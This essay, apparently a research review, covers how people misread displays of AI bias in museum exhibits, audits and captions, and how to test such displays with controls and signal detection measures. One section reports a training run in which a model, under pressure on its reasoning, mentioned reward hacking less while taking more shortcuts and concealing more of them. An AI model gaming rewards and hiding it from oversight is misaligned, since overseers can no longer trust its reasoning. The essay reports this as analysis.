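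Guiding questions reduce this risk by sending users to particular comparisons, such as the lowest threshold at which the software identifies Peirsol and then James. But the questions also steer users towards the intended conclusion, as does the tool's name, which the team acknowledges primes people to expect mistakes. Another weakness is that the team picked the 72 photos the software searches to illustrate the problem. The evidence for unequal error rates comes from earlier research, in which the rates were 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for white men. Sceptics would be right to suspect that the team chose convenient photos for the tool, but that is no reason to reject the earlier research. Selecting photos at random from a large public collection would remove the objection, though it might make the pattern harder to see.

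The team tried the tool with three panels of four to seven activists. One activist had "always thought it was 100% accurate", so the tool contradicted at least that person's prior belief. But the panels said little about the threshold, the main thing the team wanted to teach. The pilot recorded reactions but did not test what people had understood, and activists may have been more willing than most visitors to accept the message.

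### One visitor's result and the pattern behind it

In the art installation *AI-rays* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a camera photographs each visitor, and GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model, guesses their identity, personality, interests and wealth from how they look. About ten seconds later, a large screen shows the visitor as a skeleton with a bag of items chosen to fit the guesses.

Two of the 15 people who tested the prototype were women who received beauty products. One saw a stereotype and said she never wore makeup. The other said the products were "exactly what I use every day". Both reactions were reasonable, because a stereotyped guess will be right about some people. But neither woman could tell from a single bag whether the system gives beauty products to most women.

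The researchers could see patterns in the system's guesses because they also ran it on 144 photos of men and women from three ethnic groups. It tended to associate women with yoga and vegetarianism, and men with technical expertise. A wall showing the last 50 visitors and their bags would let the public look for such patterns too. Without it, visitors may conclude that AI can read them well, since most participants found the guesses fairly accurate.

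Some participants wanted a second turn to see whether the results were insightful or random. Three tried to disguise themselves, and one who wore a cap and mask was given the belongings of a suspicious character. That person could have learned more by taking off only the cap. The few people who thought their results were untrue rated the experience more positively and joined in discussions afterwards. This finding could be chance with so few people, but it gives museums some reason not to fear contradicting visitors.

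### Putting people and models through the same test

Visitors who have just seen a model's stereotypes may leave thinking that only machines have them. Experiments by Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge showed that people tend to overlook bias in their own decisions. A museum could counter this by giving visitors and a model the same task and displaying both sets of answers without labels. Visitors would judge how biased each set was before learning which was theirs.

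An exhibit could take its task from PictoPercept, a research toolkit. In *Picturing Perceptions*, Khanna, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 283 US adults 64 pairs of faces and gave them up to five seconds per pair to choose the person likely to earn more. They then gave the same pairs to GPT-5 and compared both sets of choices with official earnings data. People, including Asian participants, underestimated the earnings of Asian Americans, the highest-paid group. The researchers report that GPT-5 was much more biased than people, especially against women.

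However, a museum should not copy the scoring. Median weekly earnings were $1,759 for Asian men and $942 for Black women. The researchers divide the first figure by the sum of the two and conclude that an accurate person would choose the Asian man 65% of the time. But they asked who was more likely to earn more. Someone who knew only these figures should choose the Asian man every time, which the toolkit would count as bias.

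The comparison with GPT-5 is also uneven. The researchers ran GPT-5 100 times and kept its most common answer for each pair, so a man it chose in 60 runs counted as 100%, while a man chosen by 60% of people counted as 60%. This makes GPT-5 look more extreme than it was. Its published score for Latino men is 1.04, but the paper's formula can't produce a score above 1, so the scores must be on another scale.

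An exhibit could avoid much of this by asking visitors and the model for percentages, such as how often a man from one group earns more than a woman from another. Pooled answers from many visitors would be more reliable than individual scores, because each group appears in only 16 of the toolkit's pairs. A visitor choosing at random could easily pick a group's faces anywhere from 4 to 12 times. Khanna and colleagues studied people's stereotypes but did not test whether seeing the results changes those stereotypes.

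### Guessing how many doctors are women

Suppose an image generator has drawn 1,000 pictures of "a doctor", of which 120 show women, in a country where women are 40% of doctors. (These figures are invented.) A museum could reveal them in four steps:

1. The visitor uses one slider to guess the share of women in the pictures and another to guess their share among real doctors.
2. The screen shows 20 of the pictures, chosen at random. The visitor counts the women and can revise the first guess.
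3. The full count, 12%, appears on the same scale as the guesses.
4. The real figure, 40%, appears too, along with a mark at 50% for equal numbers.

The sample lets visitors see some evidence for themselves before they trust the museum's count. It also shows the variety of faces that a composite portrait blends away. A visitor who guessed 30% and then counts two women among the 20 already has a reason to doubt the guess, because a model that drew 30% women would produce two or fewer in only about 4% of samples of this size.

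But small samples vary. If the true share is 12%, about 8% of visitors would see no women and 21% would see four or more. Staff could ask visitors to predict how many women the next sample will contain and then draw it. In *Imagining Replications*, Hullman, Kay and colleagues (2017) found that a similar exercise, predicting how an experiment's results might vary, improved people's memory of the results and their estimates of the uncertainty.

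The museum asks about real doctors as well because visitors can be wrong about the model, about the world, or about both:

| Visitor | Guess for the pictures | Guess for real doctors | What the visitor learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expects a fair model | 35% | 40% | The model draws far fewer women than there are |
| Thinks few doctors are women | 12% | 15% | The guess about the model was right, but the model isn't accurate |
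| Expects an extreme bias | 2% | 40% | The bias is real but smaller than expected |

If the exhibit had only the first slider, the visitor who guessed 12% would seem the best informed of the three. This visitor would also have little reason to call the model biased, because they assumed it was copying reality. The exhibit has to show the real figure last, since visitors who saw it earlier might base their guesses on it.

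The last step deliberately leaves open what the company should do. Khanna and colleagues also score people against two standards, the real figures and equal treatment of every group, and someone can do well on one and badly on the other. Two visitors can accept the count of 12% and still disagree about the company's next step if one wants the generator to match the workforce and the other wants equal numbers.

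### Explaining what a picture means

Contextual framing means telling visitors what a display is evidence of. For a composite portrait of "a felon", it means explaining that the face summarises a model's output and is not evidence about felons.

The online exhibit *The Latent Gaze* takes this approach. According to *GLEaN*, it presents the project's goals, methods and portraits as a story with animations, and several courses at Duke University already use it. *GLEaN* also says this framing partly reduces the risk of confirmation bias. That is plausible, but the paper's experiment did not include the exhibit, so it provides no evidence about the framing.

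Axios' *Museum exhibit on AI prompts hard questions* describes a much more loosely framed exhibit, "Adventures in AI", which ran at the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, until September 2025. Visitors could try Claude and ChatGPT and see how much clean water a question to a model used. They could also open filing cabinets full of empty folders, each labelled with data that AI models lack, such as crop species lost to industrial farming. The folders address selective attention, because people rarely notice what is missing from a display unless something marks the gap.

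Eric Dimond, the museum's senior director of exhibits, told Axios that the exhibition aimed to start conversations, not to call AI good or bad. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sponsored it, though museum officials said the company had no say in the content. At the end, visitors shared their hopes and fears, including better healthcare and job losses. Many people probably arrive with those hopes and fears, so the museum would have learned more by also asking at the entrance. Axios doesn't report any measure of what visitors understood.

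An open approach makes it easy for visitors to leave with the opinion they brought. A pointed one like Face Mis-ID's gives people who disagree a reason to distrust it, much as a warning about political bias made people resist ChatGPT's arguments. Asking visitors to guess and then showing them a count may avoid both problems, because they get a definite answer without being told what to think of it.

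Artists tend to favour work that is open to interpretation. In *AI in the Public Eye*, Hemment, Currie and colleagues (2023) report on three workshops in 2020 where academics and three artists discussed how art can help the public understand AI. They recommend using spectacle to draw people in, then adding discussion and other activities around the work. They also value interpretation over explanation. That may suit art about power or labour, but an ambiguous picture of a social group lets people fill it in with what they already believe. The workshops recorded the artists' intentions and did not measure what audiences took from their work.

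### What staff and parents add

The museum study *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) cites earlier research on gaps between the interpretation designers intend and what visitors do. Unlike a caption, museum staff can respond immediately when they hear a visitor misread an exhibit, for example by saying "so most felons do look like that."

Guides can also pass on their own mistakes. Signs at the Virtually Human exhibit had questions about how "you" do something and then how an AI does it, and parents used these questions to help their children. When the model couldn't classify a five-year-old girl's face as silly or serious, her mother suggested that the girl's mouth had been silly but her eyes hadn't. The girl later gave the same explanation herself. Greenwald and colleagues take this as a sign that she understood that the AI looks at different parts of her face.

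She may have, but her mother had described how a person would judge the face, and nobody checked whether the model did the same. The boy with the glasses had shown that the model could use different clues. A better prompt would have been "How could we find out?" The girl could then have tested the model by making silly eyes with a serious mouth. The researchers' seven case studies, based on observation and interviews, give more insight into visitors' thinking than the other accounts of exhibits, but the researchers did not test what children understood before and after.

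Museum staff aren't always available to explain an exhibit, and parents may not know the answers. Carnegie Mellon University's *Adding AI to Museum Exhibits Increases Learning, Keeps Kids Engaged Longer* reports that AI guidance at a hands-on science exhibit helped children learn more. An exhibit about AI bias is meant to make visitors question AI, but they might defer to such a guide, so it may work best if the guide asks for predictions and people do the explaining.

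Better evidence on AI exhibits may be coming. IMLS, the US federal agency that funds museums and libraries, lists an Exploratorium project to produce a handbook of tested strategies for teaching families about AI. It also lists a grant for AI exhibits for girls aged 8 to 18 and an external evaluation of them.

### When people remember the picture but not the caption

Even a visitor who understands a display may later remember only its most striking part. A dark-skinned face labelled "a felon" is easier to recall than a paragraph about training data, and a phone photo of the face may leave out the paragraph. Remembering only that the face was AI-generated may not help much, given what AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki found about such labels.

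The *GLEaN* experiment can't show how serious this problem is, because the researchers measured attitudes straight after the display and say they don't know whether the changes last. Gupta, Karduni and Wall (2023), in *Belief Decay or Persistence?*, compared people's beliefs immediately after seeing new data with their beliefs after a delay, such as five minutes. They distinguished people who kept their new belief from those who drifted back towards their old one and those who moved further towards the data. It would be disappointing if museum visitors drifted back, but worse if they forgot that the portrait showed a fault in a model and remembered the face as what a felon looks like.

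A museum can make the explanation harder to separate from the portrait by building it into the picture. It could surround the portrait with 20 of the faces that went into it, or pair it with another model's portrait for the same prompt. Two different faces labelled "a felon" can't both be what felons look like, and a visitor who photographs them together keeps that comparison.

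## Designing reports that leave less room for misreading

Most people come across evidence of AI bias in a report, where they can't ask questions. The report may be an audit of how a model treats different groups, a developer's documentation of a model's abilities and faults, or, often, a news graphic based on one of these. Even if a long report is careful throughout, usually only one chart and its caption circulate, so these need to make sense on their own.

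Suppose an auditor runs 400 job applications through a hiring model, 200 from men and 200 from women. The model shortlists 60 of the men (30%) and 40 of the women (20%). The auditor still has to decide which applications to include in the report, what to compare the 20% with, how to show the uncertainty, what caption to write and what result would have led to a different conclusion.

### Picking cases by a stated rule

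Individual cases make statistics vivid, but they can support almost any story. This auditor could fill a page with strong applications from the 160 women the model rejected, or give the opposite impression with a similar page from the 140 rejected men. Readers who dislike the conclusion will suspect hand-picking, as they reasonably might with the photos in Face Mis-ID. The auditor can address this suspicion by choosing a selection rule before seeing the results, such as "ten men and ten women, drawn at random", and printing it beside the cases.

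Random draws can still mislead if the source is unbalanced. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on parole decisions that used profiles based on the records of defendants in a US county. The researchers point out that a random sample would contain too many Black defendants, most of whom had reoffended, so participants might form a worse opinion of Black people from the sampling alone. They balanced the sample by race, sex and reoffending, then copied each criminal record so that it appeared once each for a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman.

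If someone treats these four people differently, their criminal records can't be the reason. But the set no longer resembles real defendants, and anyone who uses a set like this in a report has to tell readers that.

The same method would help with the hiring model. Suppose the auditor submits every application twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 3. The names then account for about 3 points, and differences between the men's and women's applications account for the other 7. Those 7 points may also be unfair, for instance if the model penalises career breaks, but the developer would need a different fix for them.

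### Text, bar charts and the comparisons people make

Readers don't always make the comparison a report is about. *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the report's format makes a difference. In the first experiment, 1,326 Americans repeatedly chose between two models to invest with. One had paid men and women the same return. The other had a higher average return but favoured one gender, for example paying men 40% and women 80% when the fair model paid everyone 50%.

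People who read the returns as text chose the fair model 49.8% of the time, compared with 34.8% for people who saw bar charts. The researchers suggest that written numbers are easy to subtract, while a bar chart draws attention to the tallest bar. Consistent with this, participants who saw bars more often said they had chosen whichever model paid their own gender most.

The advantage of text disappeared in a second experiment, which tested eight wordings and four styles of bar chart on 410 people. People chose the fair model 42.7% of the time with bars and 41.0% with text. Gaba and colleagues argue that the two experiments aren't comparable because the second used only two sizes of bias. But if text generally helped people compare groups, it should have helped at those two sizes.

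The small lead for bars means little either. The paper reports it as highly significant, but the test treated 100 computer-generated resamples of the same participants as if they were new data.

These choices also don't show whether people noticed the bias. Among people investing for themselves, only 26.1% of women and 17.3% of men picked the fair model if the biased one favoured their own gender. Those shares rose to 68.5% and 49.6% if the bias went against them. Some of those who chose the biased model may have seen the bias and decided to profit from it.

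So there is little reason to prefer text to bars in general. What a report plots may matter more. If a chart shows one bar for men and another for women, readers have to work out the difference themselves. The auditor could instead plot the 10-point difference on a scale with zero marked. Gaba and colleagues recommend highlighting differences between groups, though they didn't test a chart like this.

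### Showing the spread

The displays in those experiments showed only average returns, so participants couldn't tell whether an average was based on ten past clients or ten thousand.

With 400 applications, the 95% interval for the hiring model's 10-point gap runs from about 2 to 18 points. If the auditor had tested only 40 applications and the model had shortlisted 6 men and 4 women, the bars would look identical, but the interval would run from about −17 to 37 points. The nurses and planners in Rollwagen and colleagues' study often misread such intervals, so it may help to explain the uncertainty in a sentence as well. For example, the report could say that a model that shortlisted men and women at the same rate would produce a gap of at least 10 points about 2% of the time with 400 applications, and more than half of the time with 40.

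The parole experiment shows how easily small numbers can mislead even researchers. Its 48 participants, all Americans with no professional experience of parole decisions, read profiles of candidates and granted or denied them parole. They did this alone, with recommendations supposedly from an AI system, and with recommendations plus a "fairness explanation". The explanation was a chart showing how biased the system was towards Black or white people and which features contributed to the bias. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts. They measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates.

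| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and fairness chart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average racial gap in accuracy | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected from unbiased people who are right 60% of the time | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |
| Overall accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

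Daish and colleagues conclude that the fairness charts made decisions fairer. But they recorded only the size of the gap between each person's accuracy for the two racial groups, not its direction, so chance differences couldn't cancel out. Someone who decided alone saw four candidates of each race. Getting three right in one group and two in the other counts as a gap of 25 points, and unbiased people would often make such splits. The third row of the table, which is a calculation and not a result from the paper, shows that the gap would shrink by about half just because people made more decisions.

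The gaps with AI advice are even smaller than this calculation predicts, but that isn't good evidence of fairness either. The advice was right equally often for both races, so anyone who always followed it would have had no gap. Daish and colleagues write that they simulated the design beforehand and found that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect, which is hard to reconcile with the calculation.

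The reported share of parole denials that were correct also rose from 45% to 63%. But half of the candidates had reoffended and participants without help were right 60% of the time, so more than half of all their denials must have been correct. The 45% is an average of each person's share, and it may be low because each person made only eight decisions and some denied parole to few or no candidates.

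The experiment therefore leaves open whether fairness charts reduce bias. This problem doesn't affect the finding that usability fell, and overall accuracy didn't improve. To test the charts properly, researchers could give people the same number of decisions in each condition. Auditors can make the same mistake if they average the size of the gender gap across 50 job categories and ignore its direction, because a fair model will then look biased whenever the categories are small.

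### What the caption claims

Some readers believe a caption even when the chart contradicts it. In a third experiment, Gaba and colleagues showed 209 people bar charts, some with the warning "This robot is unfair to a specific gender". Participants chose the fair model 38.0% of the time without a warning, 54.2% when the warning was on the biased model, and 25.4% when it was on the fair model, even though the fair model's two bars were equal. Participants may have assumed, reasonably enough, that whoever wrote the warning knew something the chart didn't show.

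Gaba and colleagues conclude that telling people a model is biased has more effect than showing its biased record, but this depends on the record. In their second experiment, participants chose the fair model 25.7% of the time when the biased model's returns were 55% for one gender and 65% for the other. When the returns were 35% and 85%, which have the same average, they chose it 58.0% of the time, a bigger change than the warning produced.

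Captions can also help readers find what they expect in an unclear chart. In *Confirmation Bias: The Double-Edged Sword of Data Facts in Visual Data Communication*, Li, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 1,080 Americans whether COVID vaccination should be mandatory and whether a plant-based diet is healthier than one with meat, then showed them a grid of 25 bars on each topic. The researchers had invented the data and adjusted it until about half the people in a pilot saw a rising trend and half saw a falling one.

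Some participants also read a sentence about the data, for example that eating more plants was associated with lower disease risk. Everyone then rated how strongly the chart supported or refuted the original statement, from −100 to 100. The table shows how far these ratings leaned towards participants' existing beliefs.

| Sentence beside the chart | Average lean towards prior belief |
| --- | --- |
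| None | 18.6 |
| Agrees with the reader | 26.0 |
| Disagrees with the reader | 12.0 |

Sentences about a correlation had the strongest effect (28.1 when they agreed with the reader and 8.5 when they disagreed). Sentences that only gave an average made no significant difference. Li and colleagues also found that sentences that agreed with the reader increased the lean significantly only when the chart had matching visual highlights. But the scores were close, at 26.9 with highlights and 24.8 without, so the highlights may have added nothing.

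The researchers think sentences that disagree with the reader could be a remedy for confirmation bias. In a published report, though, everyone reads the same sentence, so it disagrees with only some readers. If the effects are similar on both sides, a sentence in favour of plant-based diets would leave believers at 26.0 and doubters at −12.0, 38 points apart. Without the sentence, they would be at 18.6 and −18.6, about 37 points apart. The sentence would move both groups about 7 points in the same direction, so it would not bring them closer together.

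Li and colleagues argue that people weren't simply repeating the sentence, because the lean would have fallen below zero when the sentence disagreed with them. But people who partly followed the sentence would produce the same result. Li and colleagues also suggest that software could ask for a reader's opinion and then display a sentence that challenges it. Two readers with opposing opinions would then get opposite descriptions of the same ambiguous chart. An honest caption for both readers would be that the data show no clear trend.

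Readers also commonly mistake a statement about a model for advice about the world. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the model's output. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. In the first of two experiments, which had 93 participants, one group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom, and a third also read explanations, including one that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

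People who read the explanations were more willing to recommend these changes to Tom as a way to earn more. The prediction alone had no such effect. Some of the increase could be reasonable, because only the third group learned that each feature affected the prediction, and things that predict salary are somewhat more likely to cause it. But the third group didn't rate the features as significantly better predictors than the second group did. This suggests that the "if Tom had" wording encouraged people to think about causes, but the evidence is weak because each group had only about 30 people.

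In the second experiment, with the other 271 participants, Tešić and Hahn pointed out that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes. This correction weakened the effect of the explanations. The same note would suit a report that includes feature attributions, since the property experts in Bauer and colleagues' experiment also mistook figures about a model for facts about housing. It would be safer still to always write "the model would have predicted a higher salary" rather than "Tom would have earned more".

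For the hiring audit, a news site might use the caption "AI hiring tools discriminate against women". A more precise caption, with invented figures, would be:

> In a test of 400 applications, this model shortlisted 20% of women and 30% of men, a gap of 10 points (95% interval: 2 to 18). When we submitted the same applications under both men's and women's names, the gap was 3 points (1 to 5). We did not test other models or compare this one with human recruiters.

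The first caption is about all hiring tools, although the auditor tested only one. It also implies that gender caused the whole gap. The second caption lets readers who think AI is sexist see that most of the gap didn't come from the names, and lets readers who think AI is neutral see that some of it did. This caption is too long for a headline, but "Hiring model shortlisted fewer women than men in test" is short and accurate.

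### Saying what would count against the conclusion

Reassuring evidence needs the same care. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The researchers were looking for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes the report's finding that words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run.

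A chart of that decline would be easy to misread as good news, especially for someone who already trusted the developer. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the pressure on its reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the decline.

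Google could discover this because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. Developers who claim in documentation that a model takes fewer shortcuts should describe a check of this kind and the result that would have contradicted the claim. Critics could misuse the figures too. The 36.4% comes from a small experimental run, so it isn't evidence that Gemini 4 Argon hides a third of its shortcuts.

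In the hiring audit, the auditor could write down before the test that a gap below 1 point between men's and women's names would count as evidence against a direct effect of gender. Readers would then know that the auditor hadn't chosen the threshold to suit the result.

### Whether to withhold explanations

People misread explanations in so many ways that it might be better not to publish them. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) discusses this objection in medicine. Critics argue that explanations can be wrong about the model and that users more readily believe the ones that confirm their views. They would rather rely on trials that show whether a tool works, just as doctors already prescribe some effective drugs without knowing the mechanism.

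Cinà and colleagues reply that misuse calls for training and better design. They note that many researchers misuse p-values, but argue that this is no reason to abandon significance testing. European rules on medical devices already cover user training. Explanations can also reveal faults, for instance when a model treats a lab result as harmless but the doctor finds it worrying. They agree that explanations can't replace rigorous evaluation, but they see no need to choose between the two.

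The comparison with p-values helps their case less than they suggest. Researchers still misuse p-values after decades of statistics courses, and some statisticians do want to abandon significance testing. Training in AI didn't stop participants in the study by Ehsan and colleagues from reading too much into a robot's numbers. Still, a hospital can train its staff, test whether the training works and correct people who misuse a tool. A newspaper can't do any of this with its readers, so only the argument for better design applies to news graphics.

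An explanation should therefore appear in a public report only if people who see it reach more accurate conclusions than people who don't. Several of the explanations in earlier experiments would fail that test. LIME scores made investors' decisions worse, and saliency maps didn't help people recognise a biased face-recognition model. Counts and a fair comparison show more directly than these explanations whether a model treats groups differently.

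Auditors and developers, unlike other readers, need to find out why a gap exists. If the hiring model penalises career breaks, a feature attribution might be the first clue, and an auditor can check it by adding or removing a break and running the application again. The auditor could put the shortlisting rates and name test results in the main report, and the attributions in a technical appendix with instructions for repeating that check.

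## Testing whether viewers read the display or their own beliefs

Designers usually test a chart of AI bias by showing it to people and asking what it shows. A correct answer is evidence that someone read the chart only if people who hadn't read it would have answered differently. If the model is biased and 80% of viewers say so, the chart may still not be working, because anyone who assumes that all AI models are biased would give the same answer without looking.

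Confidence and satisfaction can also be high when an explanation is useless. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation will satisfy people more than none, so a group without explanations is a poor comparison. A stricter comparison is a placebo, a text that looks like an explanation but contains nothing useful. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared placebos with useful explanations among people learning when to claim Social Security, the US state pension. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, summarise this line of work as showing that people find placebos and useful explanations equally satisfying. In their own experiments, which used language models in place of human readers, mismatched explanations raised confidence about as much as real ones and didn't improve accuracy.

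### Comparing the display with a control

Suppose researchers want to know whether composite portraits show people that an image generator gives workers in low-paid jobs darker skin. They could test this in five steps:

1. Ask each participant how likely they think it is that an image generator would do this.
2. Assign participants at random to see either the biased model's portraits or a control display, with portraits of the same jobs from a model without the pattern.
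3. Ask an open question, such as "What, if anything, did you notice?"
4. Only then ask whether the model gave workers in low-paid jobs darker skin, since this question suggests an answer.
5. Compare the answers of the two groups, overall and by prior belief.

Suppose 100 people see each display. Of those who see the biased model's portraits, 80% report the pattern, but so do 60% of those who see the control. Most of the control group therefore reports a pattern that isn't there. Without a control group, which the GLEaN experiment lacked, the 80% would look like a success.

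### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check AI systems for inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory assumes that each viewer forms an impression of how biased a display looks. These impressions follow a bell curve across viewers and are higher on average for the biased display than for the control. A viewer answers "biased" if their impression is above a threshold.

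Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between them. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of people who report bias in the biased display (the hit rate) and F is the share who report it in the control (the false-alarm rate). The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 80% becomes 0.84. In the example, sensitivity is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. The criterion is −½ × (0.84 + 0.25) = −0.55, and the minus sign means people lean towards answering "biased". With the same sensitivity and no lean towards either answer, 62% would have reported bias in the biased display and 38% in the control.

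A summary table with a 70% hit rate and a 40% false-alarm rate in the same test would be a better display than the portraits, because its sensitivity would be higher, at 0.78. Anyone who saw only the hit rates would think it was worse.

With 100 people per display, the 95% interval for the sensitivity of 0.59 runs from about 0.2 to 1.0. With 25 per display, it would include zero. The formulas also fail if everyone gives the same answer, because z is then infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction that adds half a response to each count. If all 20 viewers of a display report bias, the corrected share is 20.5 ÷ 21, or 98%.

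Step 1 of the test pays off when researchers split the results by prior belief. Suppose half of the participants expected bias and half doubted it:

| Viewers | Report bias in biased display | Report bias in control | Sensitivity | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected bias | 95% | 85% | 0.61 | −1.34 |
| Doubted it | 65% | 35% | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Everyone | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |

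The people who expected bias were only slightly less sensitive to the display than the doubters, and with 50 people in each cell that difference could easily be chance. The display shifted their answers by only 10 points, compared with 30 for the doubters, mainly because they were already close to 100%. Comparing the shifts alone would therefore make them look like much worse readers. Higham warns of a similar error in research on misinformation, where a difference between average ratings can change just because people's thresholds do. Sensitivity calculated for everyone together is lower than for either group because it mixes people with different thresholds, so a pooled result can make a display look harder to read than it is.

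A lean towards one answer can be reasonable. The best threshold depends on how common bias is and how serious each kind of error is, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* explains for people checking AI-assisted work. Suppose a viewer thinks 80% of such models are biased and only wants to be right as often as possible. With a sensitivity of 0.59, this viewer should answer "biased" about 98% of the time even when looking at the control, because the display rarely gives enough evidence to outweigh the prior belief. Researchers who want to treat a lean as an error should therefore tell participants, after the open question, that half of the displays come from a biased model.

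### Leans that accuracy scores hide

Benk and Miller's experiment shows why both measures are useful. Their 290 participants judged whether 16 words contained a given theme. Some had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present. The shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation (−0.34).

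The group without AI was very reluctant to report a theme, with a criterion of about 1.16, so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but whether it is harmful depends on whether missing a theme is worse than reporting one that isn't there. They also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task didn't predict the criterion. To show that, they would need to compare how far the recommendations shifted experts and novices.

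Research on fake news shows how much a result can depend on the control items, which in this case are true headlines. The games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* teach players to recognise manipulation. In 2023 Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed experiments on them and found that players had become readier to call any headline false, including true ones, and were no better at telling the two apart. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that such games and videos improve people's ability to tell true from false. The larger analysis is better evidence on whether the training works. Neither team could have measured that ability with false headlines alone. Similarly, researchers can't tell whether people are reading a model's portraits if they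 show them only portraits from a biased model.

### Belief bias in tests of explanations

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits one's beliefs instead of by its logic. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) gives the example of an argument that birds can't fly because all birds are animals and animals can't fly. The argument is valid, but people reject it more often than the same argument about cats. *The neural correlates of belief bias* summarises evidence that people are more willing to answer "valid" when a conclusion is believable, and that belief also affects accuracy under some conditions, such as when arguments are complex and there is no time limit.

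González and colleagues argue that belief bias also distorts tests of explanations. In human forward prediction, people see an explanation and guess what the model answered, whether or not that answer is right. If the model is usually right, people can score well by answering the question themselves. The researchers therefore included a model whose answers no reasonable person would give.

Participants read a question and a short Wikipedia passage, then marked the words they thought the model had chosen as its answer. A good model got about 75% of the questions right. A poor one had learned to pick the first occurrence of the question's last word in the passage. Asked when the Latin version of "Norman" was first recorded, it would answer "recorded". The researchers also included some adversarial examples, which are passages with an added sentence that misleads models but not people.

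Some participants saw highlights on the ten words with the highest attribution scores, calculated with either integrated gradients or a simpler method, plain gradients. Everyone saw the model's real answer after each guess. The table shows how often the 123 participants guessed that answer correctly, leaving out each person's first 15 questions as practice.

| Model and passages | No highlights | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
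| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good model, ordinary | 45% | 84% | 79% |
| Good model, misleading sentence | 38% | 52% | 49% |
| Poor model, ordinary | 16% | 58% | 69% |
| Poor model, misleading sentence | 12% | 63% | 72% |

Without highlights, people gave the correct answer to 48% of the poor model's ordinary questions and the model's own answer to only 16%. They kept answering the question themselves even though they could see that the model didn't. Highlights helped a great deal. Integrated gradients worked better for the good model and plain gradients for the poor one, so a researcher who tested only one model would have chosen the worse method for the other.

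That reversal depends on which questions are counted. Each person answered about 35, so the researchers had excluded over 40% of the data. In the appendix, which gives results for all the questions, plain gradients did better than integrated gradients in all four rows, by 82% to 71% for the good model with ordinary passages and by 64% to 34% for the poor one. González and colleagues suggest that people need more practice with integrated gradients. If they are right, the ranking depends on how much practice people have had as well as on their beliefs.

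González and colleagues also never asked participants what they believed, and used the correct answer as a stand-in for their beliefs. Someone who predicts that the model will answer correctly may expect the model to be accurate, whatever their own belief.

In their other method, best model selection, people judge which of two models would perform better. Another 48 people compared the models' highlights side by side. They picked the good model over the poor one 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients, a difference that could be due to chance. When the alternative was a mediocre model whose answers looked more sensible, they were right 85% of the time with plain gradients but only 52% with integrated gradients, which is close to guessing. The large difference between the methods appeared only in this harder comparison. About half of the comments on integrated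 gradients there were complaints about irrelevant words, though González and colleagues note that highlighting those words may have been faithful to the model.

### Making a display with nothing to find

Statisticians have used control displays for years. *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read* (2014) describes the lineup, in which a viewer has to pick the odd one out from a set containing one chart of real data and several charts of simulated data with no pattern. With 20 charts, a guess has a 5% chance of being right. In the related Rorschach protocol, viewers look at patternless charts to learn how much structure chance can produce.

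It is difficult to decide what "no pattern" means. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) points out that some choices are naive or obviously false, and that having to choose gives researchers another way to influence the result. For composite portraits, researchers could shuffle the generated pictures between jobs before blending them. This would remove any link between job and skin tone, but if the model draws mostly men, every shuffled portrait would still show a man. A viewer could reasonably call that display biased. The portraits would also look almost identical, which might make viewers suspicious.

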